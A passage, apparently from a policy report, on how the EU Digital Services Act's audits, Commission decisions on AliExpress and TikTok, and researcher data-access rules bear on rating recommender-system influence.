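A ranker with a clean audit can still have a large influence. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 audits, none of which gave a negative opinion on compliance with the rules for recommender systems. A year earlier, between 13% and 25% of such opinions were negative. Those rules cover only disclosure and user choice, so a platform can follow them all and rank however it likes. KPMG adds that many platforms give too little detail about how they weight the parameters.

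The core duty to assess risks is closer to what a rater cares about, and the audit results for it are worse. Only 32% of the audits gave an unreserved positive opinion on it, and in 18% the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion. Overall opinions also aren't comparable between platforms. Because of open investigations by the European Commission, Facebook's and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion, while X's auditor gave a negative one despite finding no individual breach. In 2023, Meßmer and Degeling warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. A rater should use an audit's detailed findings and ignore its overall opinion.

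The Commission can demand internal documents, so its decisions sometimes contain better evidence. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that it fined the online marketplace in July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. According to the more detailed *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, the company's failings included not properly assessing how its recommender spread such products and relying on a single quantitative indicator that was a poor measure of what it was supposed to show. The Commission's own tests found many illegal products that AliExpress had recommended or advertised before removing them.

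In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described a feedback loop in which interacting with videos about sadness or body image brings more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports two further preliminary findings: TikTok didn't adequately assess this risk, and its algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic 'Rabbit Holes'*. The Commission's notice gives no figure for the strength of the loop, so a rater can use it as a reason to investigate but not as an estimate of g.

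### Data for researchers

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes two ways researchers can get data. Since 2023, eligible researchers have been able to ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that isn't. Nearly all ranking weights, exposure logs and results of past holdouts would have to be requested through regulators. KPMG's audits contain no evidence on how well the regulator route works, because it took effect after the period they covered.

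Even public data has been hard to get. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for this, and in February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access ahead of Hungary's elections. In July the Commission accepted X's promises to provide free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the promises will last and notes that few details are public.

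The data can also be incomplete. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which the official research tools left out about half of what users saw in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Topic divergence calculated from such data could be badly wrong if the missing items differ from the rest. Raters can check the data against recordings that volunteers share of their own feeds.

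Even complete logs wouldn't be enough, because researchers have to measure effects on beliefs, mood and sleep by asking people. Logs from a randomised experiment do show effects on clicks and time spent, so Stravato Emes slightly overstates the problem when it argues that platform data can show what a system did but not what that did to people.

When a platform won't provide a figure, the rater should use the whole plausible range and base the level of scrutiny on the upper end. If C's owner refused to share holdout results, the rater would plan for 2,000,000 signatures instead of 1,000,000. The owner could then lower its rating by publishing a good experiment. A rule that treated missing evidence as no effect would instead reward the owner for withholding results.
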